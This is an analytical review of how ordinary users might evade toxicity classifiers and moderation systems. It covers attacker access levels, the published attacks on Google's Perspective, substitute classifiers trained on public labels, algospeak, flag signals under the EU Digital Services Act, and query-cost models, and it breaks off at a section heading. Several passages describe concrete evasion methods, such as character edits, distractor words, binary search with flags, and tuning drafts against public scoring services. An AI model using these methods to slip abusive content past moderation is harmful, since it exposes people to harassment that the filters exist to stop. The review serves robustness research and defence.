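# Evading toxic-content classifiers with only public labels and flagging signals

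## What the attacker is assumed to know

A toxicity classifier is a model that estimates whether a text is abusive, hateful or otherwise harmful. Social networks, newspapers and forums use these classifiers because people post far more than moderators can read. Some people whose posts disappear try to word the next one so that the classifier misses it, and their success depends heavily on what they can find out about the classifier. Computer security researchers call a set of assumptions about an attacker's knowledge and abilities a threat model. The threat model here assumes an ordinary user who has never seen the inside of the classifier or the numbers it produces. This user can download public collections of comments that people have marked as toxic or not, and occasionally notices that a post has disappeared.

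### From a score to a decision

Perspective, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit, was for years the standard tool for measuring toxicity. Software sends it a comment and gets back a score between 0 and 1; the sample comment in Google's *Get started with Perspective API* scores 0.9. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" likely to drive someone out of a discussion. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day, but Perspective remains the natural example because several of the best-known evasion experiments targeted it.

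A toxicity score has no effect on a comment until somebody picks a threshold and decides what happens above it. Coral's *Toxic Comments*, documentation for an older version of a comment system for news sites, describes the full process. If a comment scores above the default threshold of 0.8, the software warns the writer and offers a chance to change it. A revised comment that scores below 0.8 goes up as normal. One that still scores above 0.8 waits for a moderator, who sees the score and accepts or rejects the comment.

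Large platforms use a similar process with more possible outcomes. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one model that predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and a separate system that decides whether to delete the post, show it to fewer people or send it to a reviewer. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes a gradual move to more advanced AI systems, with people still making the most complex decisions. Platforms differ a good deal in how much they automate. *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2023), a study of platforms' own reports to a European Union database, found that TikTok took the vast majority of its moderation actions automatically, while Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest tended to mix automation with human judgment. *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (2022) describes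 one threshold for automatically filtering out reported posts and another for letting clearly harmless new posts skip review.

Choosing a threshold is a compromise because these models also flag harmless posts. Conversation AI, the research project behind Perspective, advises against using it for automated moderation because "the models make too many errors". In *Not-in-Perspective*, Alexiou and Mertoguno (2026) inserted the word "not" before the toxic words in 800 comments, counted the results as harmless, and found that Perspective scored only about 0.3% of them below 0.5. A platform that lowers its threshold to catch more abuse will also flag more posts like these.

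The threshold also prevents the person posting from telling a near miss from a post that scored close to zero. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) looked at 36 image posts that Bluesky's automated system had missed. Of these, 22 scored at least 0.55 on a relevant category but fell short of the threshold. Although these were image posts, a threshold hides near misses in text the same way.

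Studies in this field often use two measurements. Recall is the share of toxic texts that the classifier flags, and the attack success rate is the share of altered toxic texts that it fails to flag. Suppose users write 100 toxic comments and the classifier flags 90, giving a recall of 0.90. If the users then alter all 100 comments and the classifier flags only 60, recall falls to 0.60 and the attack success rate is 40%.

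Papers calculate that second number in different ways, so comparisons between them need caution. The classifier missed ten of the comments before anyone altered them. If those ten are still among the 40 misses, a researcher who counts only the comments that the classifier originally caught will report 30 out of 90, or 33%, rather than 40%. *TextDecepter* (Saxena, 2020) instead uses the fall in accuracy, which is 30 percentage points in this all-toxic example.

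### Four levels of access

Suppose the target classifier, the one the attacker wants to get past, scores an invented insult, "you are a blorp", at 0.92 against a threshold of 0.8. What the attacker can learn about that score depends on their access to the classifier. Researchers sort attackers by this access, and *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) uses nearly the same four levels as the ones below.

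An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, and can run a private copy of the target. The attacker can then compute the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the score would move for a small change at each position in the input. The attacker can use this to estimate which letters affect the score most before trying any edits. *White-to-Black* (2019) starts with a white-box attack of this kind, which flips individual characters in toxic comments. It then trains a second network to imitate the attack, for use on a different classifier whose weights are secret.

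An attacker who can see the classifier's scores but not its weights can't compute the gradient, so they have to estimate each word's effect through queries. They usually do this by deleting a word and measuring how much the score changes. If "you are a blorp" scores 0.92 and "you are a" scores 0.10, removing "blorp" lowered the score by 0.82, so the attacker knows to edit that word. Ranking the words in a text of *n* words this way takes *n* + 1 queries. *All You Need is "Leet"* (2025) uses this method to search for the most toxic word in a tweet, with scores from Perspective. Scores also let the attacker measure the effect of each edit. An edit that lowers the score from 0.92 to 0.85 but leaves it above the threshold has still helped, and a second edit may bring the score below the threshold.

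With label-only access, that same edit appears useless because the text is flagged both before and after it. Saxena notes that, for text in particular, a label alone doesn't reveal which words matter or which of two replacements is better, unless one replacement changes the label of the whole text. To get around this, Saxena submits sentences singly and in combination to find which ones change the decision, a search that can grow exponentially with the number of sentences.

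Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, showed with images that a classifier's decisions alone can be enough for an attack. Their method starts from an input that the classifier already gets wrong, even if it is heavily distorted, and moves towards the original in small random steps, discarding any step that makes the classifier right again. Each trial step requires a query, however, and real services may limit queries. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, treat this limit as a separate setting.

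The attacker with the least access cannot query the target before sending the final text. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) call this "no interactive access" in *SoK*, a survey of 164 attacks on image classifiers. Their example is a malware writer who cannot test a program against the victim's scanner. This attacker has to do all the work on their own machine, using data and models from elsewhere.

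Suya and colleagues therefore also sort attackers by how much data they have and how closely it resembles the target's training data. They found no published attack that assumed plenty of data with only a limited resemblance, although they thought this was perhaps the most relevant case in practice. An attacker who has a large public corpus of labelled comments and faces a platform's private classifier may well be in that position.

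### The attack on Perspective's scores

The first well-known attack on a deployed toxicity classifier required the attacker to see its scores. In early 2017, Perspective had a demonstration website that showed the toxicity score of any phrase a visitor typed. In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) tried to lower the scores of nine sample phrases from the site. They assumed the attacker had no access to the model or its training data. The attacker changes the offending word, reads the new score, and tries another change if the score is still high.

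Hosseini and colleagues used only character edits, which change a word's letters but leave it readable to people. They doubled a letter, swapped two letters, or put punctuation or spaces inside the word. The edits lowered the nine phrases' scores from between 79% and 91% to between 2% and 20%. They varied the type of error to make the demonstration broader and did not look for the most effective edit. They also noticed that an edit that worked on a word in one phrase was likely to work on the same word in another, so an attacker could greatly simplify the process by building a dictionary of edits.

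Nine phrases is a small sample, and Perspective later changed. Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) retested the same edits on the same phrases in *All You Need is "Love"* and got scores between 0.38 and 0.94. They reasonably took this as a sign that Google had updated the model. How much the update would have helped a website depends on the threshold. Perspective would have flagged eight of the nine edited phrases at 0.5, but only three at Coral's default of 0.8, leaving the old edits with an attack success rate of 67%.

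Gröndahl and colleagues then applied their own attack, which removes the spaces between words and adds one harmless word. The scores of all nine phrases dropped below 0.40. They had chosen this combination through experiments with other classifiers, so they did not need the word-by-word feedback from Perspective that the 2017 attack relied on.

The same paper has some evidence that knowing the training data helps an attacker, but that an attacker without it can still do a lot of harm. One of its attacks adds distractor text, harmless words that dilute the evidence of toxicity in a message. The researchers drew these words either from a list of common English words, which requires no inside knowledge, or from the harmless half of the classifier's own training data. They measured the damage by F1, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. For two classifiers that work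 on characters, the choice hardly mattered. F1 fell from 0.75 to 0.48 or 0.50 with common words, and to 0.47 or 0.48 with words from the training data. The choice mattered more for one word-based network, where F1 fell from 0.70 to 0.27 with common words and to 0.15 with words from the training data.

### Public labels and weak signals

The threat model of the ordinary user comes from *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification* (Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos, 2020; first released in 2019). Kurita and colleagues pointed out that earlier attacks on text classifiers often assumed access to weights or raw scores, which users were unlikely to have. Users would most likely have public datasets with toxicity labels and "weak signals from what gets flagged". These flagging signals are anything a user can observe that suggests a flag, such as a warning, a removal or a sudden loss of readers.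 Kurita and colleagues objected that the attack on Perspective relies on repeated queries for scores, which systems do not always expose and which can count as a form of internal knowledge.

This objection is sensible, but the paper offers no evidence about what users of any particular platform can see, and the scores that Hosseini's group used were on a public website. The levels were also less clearly separated than the contrast suggests. Kurita and colleagues list one earlier attack, by Samanta and Mehta, among those that need scores, but later describe it as needing gradients.

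More importantly, their experiment gives the attacker public labels but not the weak flagging signals they describe. They used a public corpus of about 1.8 million labelled comments to find words associated with toxicity, then disguised or diluted those words in other comments. This is a no-query attack by the levels above, so it doesn't show how much those signals would add.

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) describes earlier work in which an attacker independently collects a labelled dataset, trains a model on it, and uses that model as a stand-in for the target. Papernot and colleagues considered this unworkable for attackers without large labelled datasets, and trained their own stand-in on the target's outputs instead. The objection is much weaker for toxicity, since a corpus of more than a million labelled comments is available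 to download. Even in a corpus that large, though, the labels may still differ from those used to train a particular platform's classifier.

The attacker trains a stand-in, or substitute classifier, on public labels and so has its weights, its scores and as many queries as a home computer can handle. If the public corpus contains many comments with "blorp" in them, most of them marked toxic, the substitute will give that word a lot of weight, and the attacker can see that it does. The attacker then alters "you are a blorp" until the substitute no longer flags it before posting it on the platform. The attacker hopes that the target relies on similar evidence, so that an edit that evades one model also evades the other. Researchers call this transfer. Papernot and colleagues attribute it to similar decision boundaries, meaning that both models separate flagged from unflagged inputs in roughly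 the same places.

The first question is whether users really can't get the classifier's scores. If they can, an attacker doesn't need the substitute model, and a platform should worry first about the kind of direct attack that worked on Perspective in 2017. If they can't, the next question is whether the altered text also gets past a classifier that the attacker has never examined, trained on data that the attacker has never seen. The insult must also remain recognizable. Scrambling "blorp" beyond recognition may get it past the classifier and count towards the attack success rate, but readers won't feel insulted.

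## Whether weights and scores are really out of reach

Outsiders can rarely access the weights or scores of a large platform's own classifier. The assumption that attackers lack this access is much weaker for a newspaper's comment section or a small forum, which may rely on a scoring service or downloadable model that the attacker can use too.

### What X has published

X, formerly Twitter, is a useful test because it has published much of its code and explained some of what it left out. When Twitter released its recommendation code in March 2023, it withheld the training data, the model weights and any code that would undermine its ability to "protect our platform from bad actors". X's overview of the code lists a component for detecting sexual or abusive posts. Twitter said in its notes on such models that it was publishing the training code for four of them, two for sexual content, one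 for toxicity and one for abuse. It withheld "several more models and rules" because of "the adversarial nature of this area".

Training code is of little use to an attacker without the training data. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, explained in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that two models trained on the same data by different methods will generally behave more alike than two trained on different data by the same method. Someone who ran Twitter's code on a public corpus would therefore only get another substitute classifier, perhaps not an especially good one.

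Twitter also had its own definitions for the labels "toxicity" and "abuse". Its toxicity model detected "marginal content like insults" that didn't break the rules, while its abuse model detected hate speech and targeted harassment that did. An attacker whose corpus labels comments only as toxic or not toxic can't train a model to make that distinction.

On August 13, 2026, X published much more, including working weights for its ranking signals and the code that filters posts (Antipov, 2026, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*). These weights set how much a copied link counts compared with a like when X ranks posts, and are separate from the weights an abuse classifier learns in training. X had withheld even the ranking weights from an earlier release "for security reasons", according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*.

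For two blog posts, Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Excluded to reduce gameability* (2026) and *Demoted, but not labelled* (2026), Clayton Bax read the part of the August code that catches coordinated spam in replies. A language model reads the thread and picks out suspicious posts, then a few hand-written checks confirm or discard its answer. The main instructions to the language model are missing. X's programmers explain in a code comment that "prompts are excluded to reduce gameability of the system". X did include a ranking model that people can run, but it is only a small demonstration version of the one X uses.

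The example concerns spam rather than toxicity, but it shows how secrecy can work once a platform moderates with language models. Bax found a setting whose name refers to Gemma, Google's family of downloadable models, but couldn't tell which model X runs. If it is a Gemma model without further training, the weights are already public and the prompt is the main secret. The published code includes some of the prompt's instructions, along with the rules that decide which replies the classifier examines. Those rules might help an evader more than the weights would, because an evader doesn't need to disguise a reply that the classifier never examines.

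Ordinary X users still see only outcomes. X has begun testing a tool that tells users whether the platform has limited their posts (Bell, *X is testing a tool*, 2026). According to Begeek's *Les shadowbans de X deviennent plus visibles, sans vraiment devenir plus clairs* (2026), the tool provides mostly aggregate statistics in raw data files, so a user would learn little about whether a particular edit lowered a comment's score.

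### How often companies allow access

X is only one company, and it discloses more than most. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 people who work on AI systems in industry what outsiders could access. Of these, 75.5% said outsiders had no access to the model itself, and 7.7% said the model was public. Outputs were much easier to get, with 49.1% saying they were freely available and 37% saying they were not.

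An attacker who needs both the model and the ability to submit inputs could attack only 4.1% of the systems, compared with 34.6% for an attacker who doesn't need the model. These figures support the assumption that weights are out of reach better than they support the same assumption about scores.

We can't tell from the survey how many social platforms reveal their scores, though. An "output" might be a score, which would give score access, or just a decision, which would give label-only access. The respondents also worked in many industries, including healthcare, cybersecurity and cars, and a hospital showing predictions to its patients is little evidence of what a platform reveals when it removes comments.

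Of the respondents, 36.5% allowed no queries, about 16% allowed fewer than 100, and about 16% set no limit. The least common answer, at 4.8%, was between 100 and 1,000 queries, yet eight of the eleven query-based attacks that Grosse and colleagues compared needed a number in that range.

A limit of 99 queries would be tight for someone attacking a toxicity classifier by deleting words. Ranking the words of a 20-word comment by their effect on the score takes 21 queries. After doing this for four such comments, the attacker would have 15 queries left for trying edits.

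Another 7.4% of respondents let outsiders submit inputs but never showed them the outputs. These outsiders are much like a user who posts a comment and doesn't see the classifier's output. Grosse and colleagues concluded that researchers need to study transfer more closely for cases like this.

### Public scores and public weights

The assumption fails completely when a site's classifier is a service that the attacker can also query. Perspective was the main example for a decade. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perspective handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, and that the New York Times, Vox Media and the comment company OpenWeb built it into their systems. Access was never fully open, because users had to apply to Jigsaw and its acceptance criteria were unclear.

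Suppose a forum rejects comments that Perspective scores above 0.8. A commenter with a Perspective API key can edit "you are a blorp" until its score falls from 0.92 to 0.74, then post it. The forum can hide scores from its users and limit how often they post, but neither prevents this, because the commenter tests the edits on Google's servers. The forum can still keep its threshold secret, as well as anything else it does with comments, such as sending them to a moderator.

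OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a free online service that checks text for harmful content, also gives attackers access to scores, which it returns for a fixed set of thirteen categories. Hartmann and colleagues object that OpenAI can change the model behind the service at any time. This is a serious problem for researchers who want to repeat an experiment a year later, but only a minor one for attackers who want to know how the service behaves now.

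Downloadable models reveal even more. Detoxify, which Hartmann and colleagues call the most used open alternative to Perspective, was trained on data that Jigsaw released for three public competitions. An attacker who downloads it has white-box access to the model on every site that runs it unchanged. If a site trains its copy further on its own moderators' decisions, the public version only approximates the site's model.

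Llama Guard, from Meta, and ShieldGemma, from Google, are harder to classify because they are language models with public weights, but they judge a text against a policy that the site writes into the prompt. An attacker can run the same model but has to guess the policy. If one forum bans all insults and another bans only threats, the same weights will flag "you are a blorp" on the first and let it through on the second. An attacker who guesses the policy well has close to white-box access, but otherwise the public model is just another substitute.

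| What the site runs | What an outsider can obtain | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective, until December 31, 2026 | Scores for any text, with an existing key | Weights and the site's threshold |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | Scores for any text, with a key | Weights and the site's threshold |
| Detoxify, unchanged | Weights and scores | The site's threshold |
| Llama Guard or ShieldGemma | Weights | The site's policy prompt and threshold |
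| A platform's own classifier | Outcomes and occasionally some code | Weights, scores, training data and any prompts |

All of these public models are substitutes for a platform's own classifier. An attacker learns nothing certain about a model at TikTok by running Detoxify, but the two models may well have something in common. Many toxicity datasets use labels derived from Jigsaw's annotation scheme, and researchers have often used Perspective's scores as training labels, as Hartmann and colleagues point out. If a platform built its private classifier partly from these materials, that classifier might share weaknesses with the public ones. Later sections cover how often this happens.

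The attacker also has to know which situation applies, and sites rarely name the classifier that screens their comments. Someone who assumes a forum uses Perspective, when it uses its own model, will trust a Perspective score of 0.74 far more than they should.

### What changes when Perspective closes

Perspective shuts down after December 31, 2026. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access or larger quotas after February 2026, so only attackers who already had access have been able to score their drafts since then.

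Sites that relied on Perspective need a replacement, and Jigsaw isn't offering to help them move. Their choice will determine what attackers can see. If a newspaper switches to OpenAI's endpoint, attackers can still get scores but not weights. If it installs Detoxify, they can get both. Only a private model would hide the scores, and a small site may not have the staff or labelled data to train one. So the end of the best-known public scoring service won't necessarily make the ordinary-user threat model more realistic.

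Hartmann and colleagues advise researchers to use open-weight models with clear version numbers instead of closed services, which makes sense for anyone who wants results that others can check. But a site that followed this advice for live moderation would give attackers a copy of its classifier. That might still be the right choice if simple misspellings already get past the classifier, because keeping it secret would then offer little protection.

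The closure also makes the published attacks on Perspective impossible to repeat. To preserve what they could, Hartmann and colleagues collected its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. They released the scores with record identifiers but without the texts, which have to come from the original datasets. This archive will be valuable for comparing classifiers, but much less so for studying evasion. It may contain Perspective's score for an insult as originally written, but usually not for the same insult with two letters swapped. Researchers could train a model to imitate the archived scores and attack that, but they would be measuring how well the attacks work on the imitation rather than on Perspective.

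Perspective's scores changed even while it was running, because Jigsaw kept retraining the model without always announcing it. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) compared older and newer scores for the same material and found severe differences that no announcement explained. Hartmann and colleagues describe one such comparison, on a set of prompts for testing language models. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, so the number of toxic prompts fell by 49%.

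Nobody had edited those prompts to evade detection. If two papers report different attack success rates against Perspective, the difference may therefore come from the versions of the model they tested rather than from the attacks. Readers need to know when the researchers ran their queries, and nobody will be able to check after December.

### Do real attackers bother with a model?

All of this concerns what attackers could do. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) concluded that real attackers mostly use simple tactics. The title is a response to a large body of research on gradient-based attacks.

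The slogan is based on three case studies involving large companies and a review of recent papers from the top conferences. Two of the case studies concern phishing, in which criminals imitate a trusted website to steal passwords. Apruzzese and colleagues published screenshots of 100 phishing pages they describe as evasive, along with their analysis of entries to a 2021 competition to evade phishing detectors.

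Phishers have a financial reason to beat detectors and can reuse a successful trick many times. If even they stick to simple tactics, someone who wants to post an insult in a comment section is unlikely to start by training a neural network to evade the classifier.

But readers can't tell from a finished page or post how its author arrived at it. A comment containing a misspelled "blorp" looks the same whether the writer guessed the spelling or tested fifty alternatives on a home computer. The phishing evidence is therefore good support for the claim that simple changes are often enough, but weaker support for the claim that nobody used a model to choose them.

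Researchers in neighbouring fields have drawn different lessons from the argument. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on software that detects network intrusions, sides with Apruzzese and colleagues. It cites their observation that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder ever using gradients to evade detection. On this view, the more practical attack is a blind change that requires no knowledge of the model and no queries.

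*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) acknowledges that real attackers may not use gradients and describes an alternative. Attackers can make random changes, see which one works best, and continue from there. They still need a model to test the changes on.

The second version seems to fit toxic comments better. Somebody with a public classifier on their laptop can delete words and try new spellings without knowing what a gradient is. They only need a score, which any of the downloadable models will provide. So evidence that attackers avoid gradients doesn't rule out that they use a substitute classifier.

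The better objection is that evasion is often not worth the effort. Grosse and colleagues note that attackers act only when they expect the benefit to outweigh the effort and expense, and a single insult is rarely worth an evening of programming. The effort is easier to justify for someone who runs a harassment campaign with thousands of posts, or who enjoys the puzzle and shares the results. One person could do the technical work and hundreds could copy the spellings. None of these studies shows how common that is.

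### How people disguise words

People were disguising words from moderation systems long before researchers modelled the practice. In *Instagram Content Moderation and Lexical Variation in Pro-Eating Disorder Communities*, Chancellor, Pater and colleagues (2016) studied 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 in communities that promote eating disorders as a lifestyle. Instagram had blocked searches for some of their hashtags and put warnings on others, and users responded with new spellings that became more complex over time. Communities that used these spellings showed 15% to 30% more participation and support for eating disorders, although this doesn't prove that the spellings or the moderation caused the increase.

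These users had a much easier problem than someone facing a toxicity classifier. Instagram restricted particular tags, so a new spelling escaped the restriction until Instagram noticed it. There was no hidden score, and anyone could check whether a tag was restricted by searching for it. Once one person found a spelling that worked, everyone else could use it too.

TikTok's moderation gives its users less information. For *You Can (Not) Say What You Want*, Steen, Yurechko and Klug (2023) interviewed 19 TikTok creators about "algospeak", which means changing or inventing words so that the platform's software won't restrict a video. The creators tried to anticipate how the software would process a video and chose words to suit, while making sure their intended audience could still find it. They complained that moderation ignored context, seemed random, made mistakes and was biased against marginalized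 communities.

Most of these creators wanted to discuss subjects such as sexuality without losing their videos, and were not trying to abuse anyone. A platform that treats every odd spelling as a sign of toxicity would punish them. The interviews are evidence of what 19 creators believed about the software, not of whether their spellings worked. A creator who changes a word and keeps the video may conclude that the new spelling saved it, even if the original would have been fine.

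In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested whether spellings like these could fool a classifier. They collected more than 600,000 altered spellings that people had written online, by looking for words that sound alike and mean the same thing but are spelled differently. When they used these spellings to attack classifiers built on BERT and RoBERTa, two widely used language models, the success rates were around 83% and 91%.

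So people have already invented enough misspellings to defeat a capable classifier, and an attacker doesn't need to invent new ones. But the researchers had the whole collection and a program to choose from it. An ordinary user knows perhaps a few dozen of these spellings and picks one by instinct, so their success rate could be much lower.

Some users replace a word with a code that their group understands, rather than altering its letters. *Toxic Bias* (2023), a study of how Perspective treats German, cites an experiment in which widely known antisemitic codes substantially lowered the scores of messages. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective systematically missed hate speech that depends on background knowledge.

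A community may do better than the modelled attacker at using coded language. Suppose a group starts using "teapot" to mean "blorp" this month. A public corpus from several years ago contains only the harmless sense of "teapot", so an attacker can't discover the code using a substitute classifier trained on that corpus. The group's members already know the code, and the platform's classifier will probably miss it until somebody labels some examples.

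Users can do all of this without training a classifier. The Instagram communities and TikTok creators seem to rely instead on shared folk knowledge. They copy spellings from one another, form theories about the software and drop whatever seems to have stopped working. They can see which word in "you are a blorp" is the problem without a toxic lexicon, a list of the words most strongly associated with the toxic label.

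A substitute classifier lets one person compare hundreds of drafts in private, which is hard to do with folk knowledge alone. It can also reveal weaknesses that few people would guess, such as a harmless word that lowers the score. An experiment with a substitute is therefore best read as estimating what a determined person or the maker of a shared tool could achieve. It probably overstates what a typical angry commenter will manage alone.

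A large community, however, can search collectively. Each member posts a few variants, the ones that aren't caught spread, and no single account makes enough attempts to look suspicious. This is a slow, disorganized version of the label-only attack, and members lose the posts that get caught.

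## What a flag reveals and what it costs the attacker

A community that searches together for spellings that evade the classifier loses a post each time a guess fails, while someone who searches alone may lose an account. What they learn from a flag depends on whether and how the platform tells them about it.

### What the user sees

The most helpful signal for an evader is a warning before the comment is posted. With a system like Coral's, a writer could learn the effect of an edit within seconds, before anyone else read the comment, but only for one revision.

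An instant block gives the user the same information but doesn't invite them to revise. Masking gives more, because a site that replaces "blorp" with asterisks shows the user which word was the problem. But a classifier that only scores whole comments can't pick out individual words, so masking suggests that the site also uses a word list and that the user is learning about the list rather than the classifier.

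Other signals, such as removal notices, arrive after the post has gone up. In *An end to shadow banning?*, Leerssen contrasts removals and account suspensions, which users can observe, with shadow bans, which they can't detect. He connects shadow bans to newer techniques such as demotion, where the platform leaves a post up but shows it to fewer people. Someone whose posts usually get 200 views may suspect demotion when the latest gets 12, but the post may just have been less interesting.

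Most posts produce no signal. If "you are a bl0rp" is still up after an hour, the classifier may have scored it below the threshold or sent it to a moderator who hasn't read it yet, or the platform may be hiding it from everyone except its author.

### The duty to give reasons

Users in the European Union are entitled to a better signal. Under Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, a hosting service must give the author of a post a "clear and specific statement of reasons" if it removes, demotes or disables access to the post, or suspends the author's account, because it considers the post illegal or contrary to its terms. This duty has applied to online platforms of every size since February 2024, according to *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023), an audit of what platforms reported under the law.

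In the statement, the platform has to name the restriction and the rule or law behind it. It must also disclose whether it acted on someone's notice or on its own initiative and, where applicable, whether software detected the post or helped decide what to do with it. An evader can use this to ignore removals that began with a complaint and focus on those that began with a classifier. Demotion also requires a statement, so a platform that follows the law can't silently demote a post for breaking its rules.

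The duty applies only if the platform has the user's electronic contact details, and it doesn't cover "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which denies many spammers this feedback. A warning that leaves the user free to post isn't one of the listed restrictions. The platform must provide the statement by the date of the restriction, which could be weeks after the post. The statement must be as precise as reasonably possible, but the article doesn't require the platform to identify the offending word or reveal a score. Someone who posted "you are a blorp" would learn very little from a notice that software detected an insult.

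Platforms also send copies of these statements, without personal data, to the European Commission's public *DSA Transparency Database*. It shows about 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over 180 days and lists 43% of the decisions as fully automated. The database covers every kind of content, and unsafe or prohibited products are among the most common violations, so the 43% is not specific to toxic comments.

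### Why flags are hard to interpret

A user may learn little about the classifier even from an honest notice, because people and software often share a decision. In a sample record in the European Commission's *API and Schema*, the technical guide to the database, the content was reported by a trusted flagger, an organization whose reports platforms must prioritize. Software did not detect the content, but the record describes the decision as partially automated. A user who received the matching notice would struggle to tell what it revealed about any one model.

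User reports can make an attacker think an edit failed when it actually fooled the classifier. Suppose an altered insult gets past the classifier, but the target recognizes and reports it, and a moderator removes it. An attacker who can't see the reason for the removal will blame the edit. This is more likely to happen the better readers can understand the disguised insult.

Delayed flags are hard to interpret when an attacker tries several versions of a post. If they post three spellings in an evening and learn the next morning that one was removed, they can't tell whether the other two passed or are still waiting for review. The platform may also retrain its classifier between attempts, so if an edit works on Monday and fails on Friday, the attacker can't tell whether the classifier changed.

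The attacker's own tests can make flags harder to interpret. Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026) point out in *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* that repeated submissions may trigger rate limits, account restrictions or human review. Later results may therefore reflect how the platform treats suspicious accounts rather than how its classifier responds to a spelling.

The Act lets users contest these errors by complaining about a decision free of charge for at least six months, and platforms may not decide these complaints by automated means alone. Smaller companies are exempt from this requirement. An attacker who appeals therefore gets a second answer, but it reflects a person's view of the post. Most services must also publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation at least once a year. Those figures might help an attacker judge how far to trust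 flags in general, but not whether a particular flag was a mistake.

### One answer, at most one bit

Even a perfectly reliable flag carries at most one bit of information, because it answers a yes-or-no question. It carries a full bit only when both answers are equally likely, and less when the attacker can guess the result. If the chance of a flag is 90%, the answer carries about 0.47 bits on average. A score between 0 and 1 with two decimal places can take 101 values, so it can carry up to 6.7 bits.

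An attacker who learns only one bit from each post can still solve an easy problem. Suppose a classifier flags a 32-word comment because of a single word, "blorp", and the attacker doesn't know which word it is. They post the first 16 words alone. If the classifier flags them, the word is in the first half, and otherwise it's in the second. Repeating this with the remaining candidates halves them each time, from 32 to 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, so five answers are enough. No method can guarantee success with fewer, because four yes-or-no answers have only 16 possible combinations.

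This works only if every answer is immediate and correct. If one answer in ten is wrong at random, in either direction, each answer provides at most about 0.53 bits, and finding the word reliably takes more than nine answers on average. If one in four is wrong, it takes more than 26. Posting the same text again may not help, because the same moderator or stored decision may repeat the error.

The search also works only if one word is decisive. Many classifiers add up evidence from the whole comment, so a comment with several mildly rude words might score 0.85 when each half scores only 0.6. With a threshold of 0.8, the classifier would flag the whole comment but neither half, and the search would stop at its first step. If each half contains a serious insult, the classifier flags both, and the attacker learns that there is more than one offending word but not where any of them is.

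The number of possible explanations then grows quickly. There are 496 ways to choose two words from 32, so finding an offending pair takes at least nine answers even under ideal conditions. If any set of words might be responsible, the minimum rises to 32 answers. After finding the words, the attacker still has to find an edit that works on them, and each failed edit produces another flag.

In practice, an attacker doesn't start with 32 equally likely words, because common sense or a public corpus will rule most of them out. If only two remain, one flagging decision is enough to tell which is responsible. Weak flagging signals are therefore much more useful to someone with a specific guess to check than to someone searching from scratch. *Label Forensics* (2025) uses outside knowledge for a related purpose, which is to work out what a classifier's labels mean when only its decisions are visible.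 It draws on an open language model, a dictionary-like hierarchy of words and a collection of harmful sentences.

### The price of a flag

Research on label-only attacks has usually counted every query equally. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argued that this misses the main expense. A platform has no reason to mind a harmless holiday photo, but posts that its classifier flags can lead to limits on the account or a ban. They proposed measuring the cost of an attack as:

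cost = Q_total × c_0 + Q_flagged × c_flagged

Here Q_total is the number of queries, including flagged ones, and c_0 is the small cost of making any query. Q_flagged is the number that the classifier flags, and c_flagged is the extra cost of each flag. This extra cost applies even when the content is harmless, so a puppy photo that the classifier wrongly flags adds the same cost as a correctly flagged violation.

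Debenedetti and colleagues estimated the costs of flagged and ordinary queries from platform rules in 2023. Meta blocked users from creating content for one day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten, and allowed up to 1,000 photos in an album. X allowed 2,400 posts a day and suspended accounts after "repeated violations", which the researchers guessed meant five to ten. They concluded that a flag costs roughly 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary query. They acknowledge that this is a rough guess, and an album limit is an odd guide to how many comments someone can post without attracting attention. But flags would remain the main cost unless the ratio were wrong by a very large factor.

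The experiments used images. In the main comparison, the researchers attacked a standard image classifier and counted a query as flagged whenever the classifier still recognized the original object. The table gives the median number of queries each attack needed to reach a set level of distortion. Some attacks limit the largest change to any pixel and others limit the total change to the image, so results are comparable only within each group. The last column uses c_0 = 1 and c_flagged = 1,000.

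| Attack | Change it limits | Total queries | Flagged queries | Cost at 1 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RayS | Largest pixel change | 328 | 244 | 244,328 |
| HopSkipJump | Largest pixel change | 3,591 | 1,789 | 1,792,591 |
| HopSkipJump | Total change | 1,752 | 953 | 954,752 |
| Sign-OPT | Total change | 2,873 | 1,528 | 1,530,873 |
| Boundary Attack | Total change | 4,555 | 3,843 | 3,847,555 |
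| OPT | Total change | 9,731 | 4,975 | 4,984,731 |

RayS has a larger share of its queries flagged than HopSkipJump does, 74% compared with 50%, but it makes so few queries that it draws only about one-seventh as many flags. Even so, altering one picture draws 244 flags, which would use up 35 accounts if each survived seven violations.

### Trading flags for ordinary posts

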